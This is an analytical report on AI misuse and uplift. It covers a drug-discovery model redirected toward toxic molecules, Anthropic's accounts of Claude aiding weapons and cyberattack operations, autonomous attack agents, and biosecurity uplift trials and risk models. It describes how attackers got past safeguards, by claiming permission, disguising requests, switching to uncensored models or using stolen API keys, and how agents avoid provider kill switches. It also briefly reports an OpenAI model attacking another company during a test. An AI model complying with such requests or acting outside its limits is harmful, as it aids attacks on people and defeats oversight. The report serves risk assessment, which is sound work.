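Researchers with no malicious intent showed how little a builder may need to change an AI system to make it harmful. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how its technology might be misused, which its scientists had never considered.

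The company had software that proposed new molecules and scored them. The score normally rewarded a useful effect on the body and penalised predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers made it reward toxicity as well. In under six hours the software produced 40,000 molecules that passed their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. Yampolskiy had imagined this kind of change in 2015, in which someone flips a sign in a system's scoring and it tries to maximise cancer cases.

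Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* rightly treats the experiment as proof that such a model is easy to redirect, but not that the new molecules are toxic. A prediction can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those in the training data. Even when a prediction is correct, most of the work remains. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* points out that a molecule also has to be stable, and that someone has to obtain the ingredients and manufacture it. The same obstacles help explain why AI has not produced large numbers of breakthrough drugs.

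The experiment did not measure uplift, since it had no comparison group and was run by experts using their own software. An attacker who wants a nerve agent can already choose a known one, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin. The cult had a faulty sprayer, a problem that 40,000 more candidate molecules would not have solved. New molecules might matter more to a state that already has chemists and laboratories and wants a weapon that existing detectors or controls would miss.

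According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers warned of a danger in the later steps, because many companies make chemicals to order and this trade was poorly regulated. They withheld the details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. Ekins's talk still lists as an open question whether the work should have been published.

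### Weapons engineers who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six operations involving conventional weapons, carried out by people who had both a purpose and the skill to pursue it. The company found the operations among users of its Claude models and shut them down.

| Who | Purpose | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | A guided rocket and longer-range missiles | Wrote and tested guidance software in place of human engineers |
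| A person in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A system to intercept torpedoes | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages, criticised the drafts and wrote some of the software |
| A small freelance team in Russia | A swarm of autonomous attack drones | Built the core software |
| A defence researcher in China | Planning how to jam radar and suppress air defences | Built about 16 software modules over 12 versions |
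| A procurement manager in Moscow | Buying goods with military uses despite European trade controls | Found intermediaries, drafted enquiries and tender documents, and did clerical work |
| A defence intelligence writer in China | Information on foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Searched public sources and drafted briefings for senior officials |

In the first four cases, which involved developing weapons, the actors already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. AI mostly gave them extra labour and saved them time. The Yemeni cell ran several copies of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Failed tests are normal in rocket development, so this one does not show that Claude's help was useless.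 Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a weapon.

These cases support Moulange's argument that people in the middle of the skill range deserve more attention. Evaluators who test only whether a model can teach a novice would miss the risk from a competent engineer who uses it to replace five colleagues. But the cases don't measure uplift, because Anthropic could see only part of each programme, and nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked with another company's model or with hired programmers.

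The people in all six cases broke Anthropic's rules, but that is different from setting out to harm someone, so it is debatable whether every case is misuse. Most of them worked for a state's defence sector or hoped to supply it, and probably regarded their work as legitimate. The torpedo interceptor is a defensive system. Yampolskiy had already noted that one community may consider a system safe and another may call it malevolent. The strongest case for misuse is the Russian swarm, whose makers trained it on footage of combat in Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as their demonstration target.

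These people lost access to Claude when they were banned, but they kept what they had already made. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that work without Claude. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences and set 12 targets in Taiwan as the software's default scenario also ran a separate model on an internal network.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well models do such work by themselves. In one test, each model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, with 12 launches per trial and a chance to revise the code after each launch. Against a parked, brightly coloured car, Claude Opus 5 hit on 80% of launches, the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 on 15% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on 5%. Across all nine settings, their hit rates were 20%, 1.6% and 0.7%. No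 model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

Kimi K3, the open-weight model, did better at dropping a simulated payload. It landed 83% of its flights within five metres of a still target and 53% within five metres of a slowly moving one, while Opus 5 reached 76% on the moving target. But when the testers jammed or falsified the satellite navigation signal, Kimi K3 ended more than 100 metres from its destination.

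In a test of skills useful for finding people, Claude Mythos Preview estimated where holiday snaps and other public photographs had been taken, with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best human players of a similar game, who see street scenes and can look around in them, had a median error of 151 kilometres. The image sets differ, so the comparison is rough. Finding a person this way used to take hours of skilled work, which protected many people who had never hidden anything.

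Anthropic acknowledges that the tests were simulations and did not measure uplift directly. It regards the results as a lower bound, because a real team could add internet research, human judgement and test flights. That is plausible for software development, but real hardware has problems that a simulation leaves out, and materials and manufacturing still limit what a small group can build.

### Delegated intent

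The Russian team designed its drones so that a small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team would have built its intent into the drones, so nobody would have had to want a particular death when it happened. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but there is no evidence that it used the swarm in combat.

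An agent that can act for weeks would let a builder delegate a whole campaign rather than one flight. Once the agent has a harmful goal and can keep working on it, the harm no longer depends on the builder's continued attention, skill or resolve, and could continue even if the builder were in prison or regretted starting it. Computer worms already keep spreading after their creators lose interest, but a simple worm repeats fixed instructions, while an agent could change its plan when a defender blocked it.

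Resolve matters because most harmful plans take time, and people give up. Suppose an attack takes 30 days of work, and each day the attacker has a 5% chance of abandoning it. Only 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of attackers would finish. If attackers only had to stay committed for one day, to set up an agent that does the rest, 95% would finish their part. The number of completed attempts would rise more than fourfold without anyone becoming more hostile. People acting out of brief rage or despair, who now mostly give up before finishing, would complete more attempts.

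This gain depends on the agent being more persistent than the person. If it had the same 5% chance each day of breaking down, refusing to continue or losing access to its model, the share of completed attacks would be back at 21%. Today's agents would need several things to do better:

- **A model that keeps cooperating.** ChaosGPT's helper declined to research weapons, and a hosted model may refuse at any step. An altered open-weight model is less likely to.
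- **A place to run where nobody switches it off.** Ciancaglini and Sancho studied malware that asks a hosted model for new code as it spreads. They call the provider's ability to revoke its access a kill switch. Malware that carries its own model avoids this, but a download of more than 10 gigabytes is hard to hide. An agent on the builder's own computer has neither problem, though the police can seize the computer.
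- **Reliability over weeks.** In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, models worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic also found a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security software detected them, with people stepping in mainly to adjust the workflow.
- **Means of doing damage.** Stolen passwords are within an agent's reach. For most physical harm it would need equipment, or people willing to act for it.

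Delegation also has drawbacks for the builder. An extortionist needs to control when the threats stop, and an agent that attacks the wrong target may expose its owner. Yampolskiy expected criminals to use AI to shield themselves from legal responsibility, and Pistono and Yampolskiy included criminals seeking such a proxy on their list. Using a proxy may make prosecution harder, but a person who sets an agent on strangers still intended the harm and misused the agent, even if they then forget about it.

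### Whether a repeat of ChaosGPT would be harmless

Someone who gave ChaosGPT's instructions to a leading hosted model in 2026 would probably meet refusals, and the provider could close the account if it noticed the run. Safeguards are imperfect, and the Yemeni cell got some of its requests past them. But the cell disguised what it was doing, whereas an openly stated plan to destroy humanity is about the easiest kind to recognise.

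An altered open-weight model would not refuse harmful requests, and no provider could cut off the builder's access. The agent would also be far more capable than GPT-3.5. The Claude models that broke into real companies had no destructive goal. The open-weight models that Anthropic tested on weapons and targeting tasks trailed its best models, by a wide margin on some tasks, and those tests did not cover hacking. But if open models remain less than a year behind overall, a builder will soon have an agent with comparable skills and no outside supervision.

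The comparison is less alarming because the Claude models had a specific target and a clear test of success, while "destroy humanity" gives an agent almost no guidance about what to do next. ChaosGPT drifted into web searches partly for that reason. A better model would break the goal into more sensible steps, but it would still face the material obstacles that stop human groups from causing mass death. A careless repeat is more likely to make strangers lose data, money or working computers, which is far short of extinction but no longer harmless. A builder who named a particular hospital or company as the target would make the agent's task much easier.

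## What AI adds to attackers' abilities in cyberattacks

AI can help someone attack computers in four ways. It can supply knowledge the person lacks, speed up the work, let one person handle more targets at once, and carry out steps without supervision. Each kind of help affects different factors in the estimate of expected harm, which is the product of the number of actors, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success, and the damage per success.

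### Four forms of uplift

Knowledge uplift occurs when an AI system gives attackers information they lack, such as how an unfamiliar company's network works or why a piece of code fails. Experts gain less from it than novices do. It mainly raises the chance that an attack succeeds, but it can also increase the number of attackers. For example, a former employee who wants a hospital's systems to fail but cannot write code may now think an attack is worth trying.

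Speed lets attackers make more attempts in the same time. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers whose AI agents broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal passwords, all in less than six hours. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* reports that another attacker used a dozen agents to test ways past security software, producing nearly 80 test modules in days rather than weeks. Speed can also make an attempt more likely to succeed. An attacker can get in by exploiting a flaw before the victim installs the update, and a thief who copies the data within an hour may be gone before anyone responds.

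AI also lets attackers make more attempts by handling more targets at once. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found one method that worked and tried it on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, adapting it slightly for each. A successful attack does more damage if the breach exposes many other organisations.

An autonomous agent can keep working overnight without the attacker's attention. The attacker can therefore make many more attempts, but each may be less likely to succeed, since nobody corrects the agent's mistakes and defenders may notice it easily. Sophos argues that stealth is hard for AI systems to learn because there is no public collection of texts on how intruders stay hidden, and training on coding tasks does not reward a model for avoiding detection.

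A hypothetical attacker works 2,000 hours a year, spends 40 hours on each target, breaks into 4% of them and does $100,000 of damage in each break-in.

| Change | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 4% | $200,000 |
| Knowledge doubles the chance of success | 50 | 8% | $400,000 |
| Speed halves the hours per target | 100 | 4% | $400,000 |
| The attacker handles five targets in the same 40 hours | 250 | 4% | $1,000,000 |
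| Agents need 4 hours of supervision per target but succeed half as often | 500 | 2% | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the agents are worse at breaking in than the attacker, but the damage is still five times the original figure. In practice the forms overlap, since few people could attack five targets at once unless software did some of the work unsupervised.

Three of the four forms act mainly through the number of attempts, which was never the largest contributor in Murray and colleagues' estimates. One explanation from their language model was a lack of infrastructure, but some attackers in 2026 avoided that problem by running their agents on other people's accounts.

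### A year of banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues that introduced the ARiES score also describes what attackers asked Claude to do. It covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions.

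Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About 67% had it write malicious software, and 84% wanted help avoiding detection. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already breached. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the technique most strongly associated with a high score. The highest scorers also commonly used Claude for other work inside a breached network, such as collecting passwords and looking for user accounts.

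This link may be partly built into the score, since Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement and password theft carry some of its highest risk weights. We would also expect the link if the score works, because someone already inside a victim's network is closer to doing damage than someone still writing tools.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, attackers moved towards later stages of an attack. They searched for user accounts inside networks 8.9% more and built attack tools 12% less. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are taking on riskier work without having to become more skilled.

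The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting intruders inside networks, more of them would appear in the second half even if their numbers had not changed. Part of the ARiES score also reflects how far the model could enable the requested harm, so a real increase in Claude's capability could raise scores even if its users had not changed. The study also cannot establish how many attackers there are, because the researchers selected accounts for their detail and did not try to count them all.

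Technical skill predicted the rest of the score poorly. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools. The correlation between this grade and the rest of the score was r = 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Removing the skill grade left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order.

If AI were letting unskilled people do what only experts used to do, the correlation would probably be weak, but it could also be weak for other reasons. For example, Claude may have graded skill badly, since an expert can write short, careless prompts and a novice's agent can produce expert-looking work. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation.

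The choice of accounts could also weaken the correlation between skill and harm. If accounts attract attention when their owners are skilled or do serious harm, the sample leaves out unskilled people who do little harm, which makes skill and harm look less closely related than they are among attackers in general. Nobody has calculated the same correlation for attackers without AI, so it may have been weak already.

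### Four groups with different aims and skills

Four individual cases give a better idea of what the people contributed. The first became public in November 2025, and Anthropic described the other three in September 2026. Anthropic's code names begin with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

| Group | Aim | What the people supplied | What AI supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, suspected of state sponsorship | Spying on governments and critical infrastructure | Overall direction, a system connecting Claude to existing hacking tools, and control of the final theft | Exploration of networks, break-ins, choices about what to try next, and sorting of data |
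| GTG-20006, linked to Russian state espionage | Spying on Ukraine, European governments and drone makers | Targets, custom tools and the workflows that ran them | Fraudulent emails, repairs to tools, commands on victims' machines, and sorting of data |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking team including two undergraduates | Gathering intelligence and finding software flaws | Research direction, a test laboratory and some hands-on intrusion | A continuous search for flaws, draft attack code, scouting and collection of documents |
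| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | Political targets and a way to pay for AI with stolen credentials | Scouting, code review, help with attack code, and software engineering |

As far as Guru and colleagues report, GTG-1002 was the only one of the four in the 832-account study, and it received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques from the catalogue, but several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to orchestration, because its operators had built a system in which Claude could link the stages of an attack and adapt to unexpected results. The operators still decided themselves whether to take the data out. They handed most of the labour to Claude, but they needed considerable skill to set up the system.

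AI added speed and labour to the Russian group's operation, which would have been dangerous anyway because the group already had the aims and resources of an intelligence service. The group used autonomy in its self-repairing tools, described earlier, but according to Anthropic a person still made each targeting decision. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

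GTG-10007 shows how misleading a label like "undergraduate" can be. The two students were studying computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Their team targeted about 50 organisations. It also ran a search for flaws, partly while the members were away, that produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in one month.

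The team's intent is less clear than its skill. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the agents collected the kind of foreign military and policy documents a state would want. Yet the team members focused their own hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. They may have been working for the state, practising for a career, or both.

The GTG-50029 case best supports the idea that AI can turn a minor attacker into a major one. A single hacktivist tracked 42 targets, including political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, then combined the stolen material with older leaks on a site where visitors could search for members of the targeted movement by name. The hacking campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software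 use a paid AI service. The keys gave the hacktivist free access and made the traffic look like it came from their owners.

### Whether sophisticated attacks need sophisticated attackers

Anthropic concludes from cases like these, and others such as the ShinyHunters data thefts, that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This could mean that one capable person can now do the work of a team, or that a person with little skill can do what used to take an expert. The cases support the first meaning much better than the second.

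The hacktivist built and ran a whole operation alone, and small teams elsewhere worked on many victims in parallel. Before AI agents, each would have had to recruit skilled helpers or attack far fewer organisations. AI therefore made up for a shortage of labour, but these cases don't establish that it made up for a shortage of skill. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 had skilled operators, and GTG-10007 had at least one trained operator. Anthropic does not describe what the hacktivist could do before using Claude, so we can't tell whether AI supplied the skill in that case.

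The best evidence against the second meaning comes from prompt logs that attackers left on their own computers while using coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Biasini and colleagues (2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, studied these logs in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* and found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Novices could make malicious software that technically worked, but it had few functions and they struggled to improve it. Advanced users got the models to produce sophisticated tools.

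Safeguards made little difference in the Talos logs. Attackers mostly told the model that they had permission, and it complied. One who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. In the underground forums that Hughes and colleagues read, by contrast, safeguards on commercial products seemed to hinder users. The two groups probably differ, since many people in the forum study only talked about using AI, while everyone in the Talos logs had used it. The Talos sample is itself biased towards attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind.

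The Talos and Anthropic findings suggest different ways AI might combine with an attacker's skill. Suppose a novice succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100 and an expert in 40. If AI doubles everyone's chances, the novice succeeds in 2 and the expert in 80, so the expert is still 40 times as likely to succeed. If AI guarantees everyone at least a 20% chance, the novice rises to 20 and the expert stays at 40, so the expert is only twice as likely to succeed. The Talos logs look more like doubling, and the weak correlation Anthropic found looks more like a guaranteed minimum.

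Both patterns could exist for different kinds of work. Most successful attacks do not require new techniques. Anthropic says the operations in its September report relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. A novice's agent may be good enough to attack a poorly defended school, while only an expert can direct an agent through a well-defended bank's network. If so, the second meaning is becoming true of attacks on weak targets but remains doubtful for strong ones.

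The skill needed to direct agents is also becoming easier to obtain. GTG-1002 stood out in 2025 because of the system its operators had built around the model. By 2026 anyone could download programs such as PentAGI that do much of the same work, and Anthropic found several groups using them. Once an expert has written and shared such a program, others need only enough skill to run it. If they run it with an open-weight model, they also do not need a company's permission.

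Anthropic's narrower claim, that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it, is better supported. Investigators used to treat advanced tools and many simultaneous victims as signs that a state was responsible, but a lone hacktivist's attack has now had both. This makes capability less useful for telling attackers apart in the formula that multiplies capability by intent, so analysts have to learn more about each attacker's intent, which is harder to observe.

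### How much outside evidence supports Anthropic's account

Most of this evidence comes from one company's observations of its own users. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the September cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical. Such cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Anthropic also warns that how autonomously the AI acts is separate from how much harm an attack does. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step.

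No other organisation has a complete view either. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that AI developers see what attackers request but little of what happens afterwards. Companies that monitor networks see the intrusion but not the prompts, and those that protect individual computers are closest to the damage but usually cannot tell whether AI helped to cause it. As attackers move to open-weight models, developers can no longer see their requests either. Estimating uplift would require connecting all three kinds of record for the same attack, and no common system exists for doing this.

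Some independent researchers suspect AI companies of exaggerating. An article on Nspirement criticised Anthropic's 2025 account of GTG-1002 for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes such traces for several groups, including GTG-20006 and GTG-50029, which partly answers the criticism. After an OpenAI model attacked another company during a test, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned that disclosures of such incidents also advertise what a product can do. A commercial motive is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it does not make the disclosures false.

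In an Ars Technica article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, security researchers compared AI with Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack tools that hackers have used for decades. They said such tools were useful but did not meaningfully increase what hackers could do. They also considered it unproven that AI could automate a complex chain of tasks with little human help.

The doubt about automation is now out of date. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, summarised by the Paris Peace Forum, an Anthropic model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three out of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. The comparison with Metasploit is stronger, because the novices in the Talos logs also gained less from the tools than seemed likely. But agents have helped most by studying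 unfamiliar systems and writing new code to suit them, which Metasploit cannot do.

The most important outside evidence is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16. Google's researchers found an exposed server running a system they named exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system studied security updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that lacked those updates. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack in which no person took part in any stage of the intrusion. A person still built and started the system, so the intent was human.

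Google considers such systems easy to start using and expects more attackers to adopt them. This assessment, from a competitor that investigated different attackers, supports Anthropic's view that autonomous attacks are spreading. It does not settle the dispute over skill, because Google did not identify the people behind exploit_agent or describe what they could do without it.

It also does not establish how well the system worked. The server held data stolen from victims, so some attacks had succeeded, but Google did not disclose how many, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Otto reports that such tools leave conspicuous traces, consistent with Sophos's findings on stealth. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, many of them probably written by AI.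 Most of the hundreds did not work. Harm can therefore increase less than the number of attempts, although a few working exploits may be enough to do damage.

Google also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers exploited before the software's makers knew about them, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count includes attackers who did not use AI, so it does not show how much of the rise AI caused. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale".

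INTERPOL, which connects the police forces of its member countries, reports a similar pattern in the Paris Peace Forum paper. It describes AI as accelerating existing criminal markets, and finds AI's effects most visible in crimes that were already profitable and easy to scale, such as online fraud. It also says that AI lowers technical and language barriers for some offenders, which is a form of knowledge uplift, but it puts more emphasis on speed and volume.

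Public reports show the same trend towards autonomy. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published cases, listed 289 by November 17, 2026. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The yearly total rose from 5 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The number of cases in which AI worked at least semi-autonomously rose from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026.

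The site's compilers warn that these figures include only what somebody noticed and wrote up. Security companies now look harder for AI, which would raise the total even if attackers' behavior had not changed. The site rates 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strongly supported and 33 as suspected, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The cases also differ in kind. All five from 2023 involved faked voices or faces, and most of those were scams rather than break-ins.

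The 25 cases that AI ran on its own seem to contradict Google's description of exploit_agent as the first such attack. The two sources probably define autonomy differently. Analysts could disagree, for example, about whether an attack is autonomous when a person chooses the target and an agent carries it out. Anthropic's cases include operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, although people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

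Counting AI-assisted attacks will become less informative as AI use spreads. Hultquist told ITPro that analysts can already assume all attackers use AI in some capacity. If that is right, the count will soon be almost the same as the count of all cyberattacks. Researchers would learn more by comparing how many victims attackers of similar skill reach, and how much damage they do, when they use AI to different degrees.

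## Biological weapons, from measured uplift to estimated deaths

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so researchers can't study past cases as they can with the many AI-assisted cyberattacks. To estimate how AI changes this danger, they first run trials to measure how much it helps volunteers with biology. They then combine the results with estimates of how many people would use that help to kill, and how many victims would die.

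### Two trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do dual-use laboratory work. From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction and no procedure to follow, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

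Five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for smaller signs of progress. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the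 internet group completed the step.

A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks as a whole, the estimate was 1.3. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial. The 95% intervals for both estimates include no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit, although a modest one is more likely than none.

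*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. In this study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 57 novices worked on eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI beat them on three.

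The comparison with experts suggests that the gain was also substantial in absolute terms, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

### Why the results differ

Better models do not explain the difference. Participants in the computer study could use models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. The laboratory trial used the same three companies' leading models from mid-2025.

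A more important difference is how much of the job the model could do. In the computer study, it could supply the whole answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. The novices sometimes made the results worse by asking poor questions or overruling good answers. In the laboratory, a person had to carry out the model's advice by hand. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that the internet group already had good instruction in practical technique, which left AI less to add.

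Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a benchmark, because one wrong material can waste days and block every later step. The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but got them right about as often. They seem to have noticed, because during the trial they came to think AI had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

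The three central tasks form a risk chain, so a real but modest benefit from AI is hard to detect. Suppose each task has a 40% chance of success, AI raises this to 48%, and the tasks are independent. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 11%. With 76 people in each group, about five would complete all three without AI and about eight with it, a difference that often occurs by chance.

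The computer study also had a weaker design. Ten of its participants alternated between working with and without AI, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the benchmark questions posted online. These flaws make the exact figure of 4.16 less reliable, but they probably do not explain most of such a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. On this evidence, the AI of 2025 would have helped a group like Aum Shinrikyo more with planning than with the hands-on skill it lacked.

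### Newer models and more skilled users

Both trials tested models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so they are better evidence about how computer work differs from laboratory work than about what AI can add today. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The company compared the help they got from an early version of its Beam model with the help they got from Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model. Kimi K3 is a suitable baseline for deciding whether to release Beam, since an attacker refused by one model can use another. But if the baseline model is itself dangerous, the total risk can be high even when a new model adds nothing. Outside experts helped write 14 criteria for marking the plans, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun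 laboratory trials for more capable models.

AI has also helped experts in planning exercises. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of that 2026 model, describes a trial with 33 biologists with PhD-level training. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks for their written protocols, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. In a 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4.5, AI nearly doubled experts' scores on a similar task.

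These results suggest that AI may also help people who already know the subject. In the OpenAI study that Walsh used for the risk-chain simulation, a chatbot raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but hardly any of their participants had much experience.

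Public laboratory trials with AI appear to have tested only novices so far. If Moulange is right that people with intermediate skills are the main danger, these trials have not yet tested the most relevant group.

### From uplift to expected deaths

A trial can show that more people would be able to make a virus, but not how many of them would want to. Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a research organisation, connects the two. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the Active Site trial, considers attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

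expected deaths = people × share able to make a virus × share who get past practical obstacles × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic.

The AI scenario assumes a system passes two tests. The first is a laboratory trial in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. The second is a planning exercise in which AI helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. All the estimates leave out safeguards that a developer might add.

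Righetti makes separate estimates for three groups of people who could afford the equipment. The table gives each value without AI, then the value in the AI scenario if it differs. "Science graduates" means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
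| Share able to make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share who get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who try each year, per 100 million | 30 | 3, then 6 | 1, then 2 |

The report's summary tables label the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the text and detailed estimates use the same numbers as the share who succeed. The second reading must be right, since Righetti expects trained biologists to overcome practical obstacles more often than novices do. It also implies that about 124,000 people could carry out an attack today, which is fairly close to the 89,000 Righetti reports, while the literal label would give about 306,000.

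Multiplying down the columns gives the expected number of attempts each year by people able to complete one. Without AI, these are 0.0060 from biologists, 0.0016 from science graduates and 0.0005 from everyone else, or 0.0081 in total. In the AI scenario, they are 0.0121, 0.0343 and 0.0104, or 0.0568 in total. Righetti gives each of these attempts a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. An epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, so expected deaths rise from about 4,000 a year without AI to 28,000 with it.

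The report's own results are probabilities of 0.15% and 1.05%, with 2,000 and 14,000 deaths. The probabilities nearly match the rounded values in the table, but the death figures are only half the table's. They are lower because the published figures are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which drew every quantity from a range. For deaths per epidemic, the range is 100,000 to 10 million. Half of the draws fall below about 1 million, but a few very large epidemics raise the average to about 2.5 million.

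For a government or developer comparing losses, the average is more useful than the median of 14,000, and it is higher. Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the simulated results are lognormal, the skewed distribution Righetti assumes for many of the inputs, their average would be roughly four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it.

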